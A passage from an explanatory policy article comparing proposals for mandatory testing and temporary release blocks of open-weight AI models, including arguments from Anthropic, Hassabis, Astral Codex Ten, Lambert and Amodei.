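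Supporters of a binding rule disagree about who should apply it. MacCarthy wants Congress to make risk assessment permanent and mandatory, with standards of public accountability. Just Security would let a model onto the American market only after it passed tests, and describes two candidates to run them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would instead have CAISI, the government's testing centre, oversee a network of vetted auditors. An industry body might have more expertise, but open-weight developers would have reason to worry about how many of its seats were held by companies with closed models.

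Anthropic's suggested limits on an agency address some of the advocates' fears. The agency might have to persuade a court before it could impose a remedy, and it could not act on its own opinion of a model's danger. In an emergency it could impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period.

A temporary block of that kind would work well for open weights if it came before release, because a developer mistakenly delayed for a month can still publish afterward. It would also need a firm deadline, which all four proposals lack, because otherwise officials could prevent a release indefinitely by putting off a decision.

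Some people who take the risks seriously would not give anyone this power yet. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments rarely act before a disaster and overreact after one, so campaigners should save their political capital and let the first serious incident lead to restrictions. On this view, AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack will give enough warning.

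The argument is fairly persuasive about hacking, where attacks are frequent and a rise would soon be visible. It is much weaker for biological weapons because attacks are so rare that AI could go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before anyone tried one, as Astral Codex Ten concedes. A ban after the first incident would also leave the model that caused it in circulation.

Lambert and Amodei agree that rules for open models need China's participation to work fully, but they disagree about what to do until China joins. Lambert thinks a national delay mostly handicaps the people who obey it, while Amodei would keep pressing for mandatory tests.
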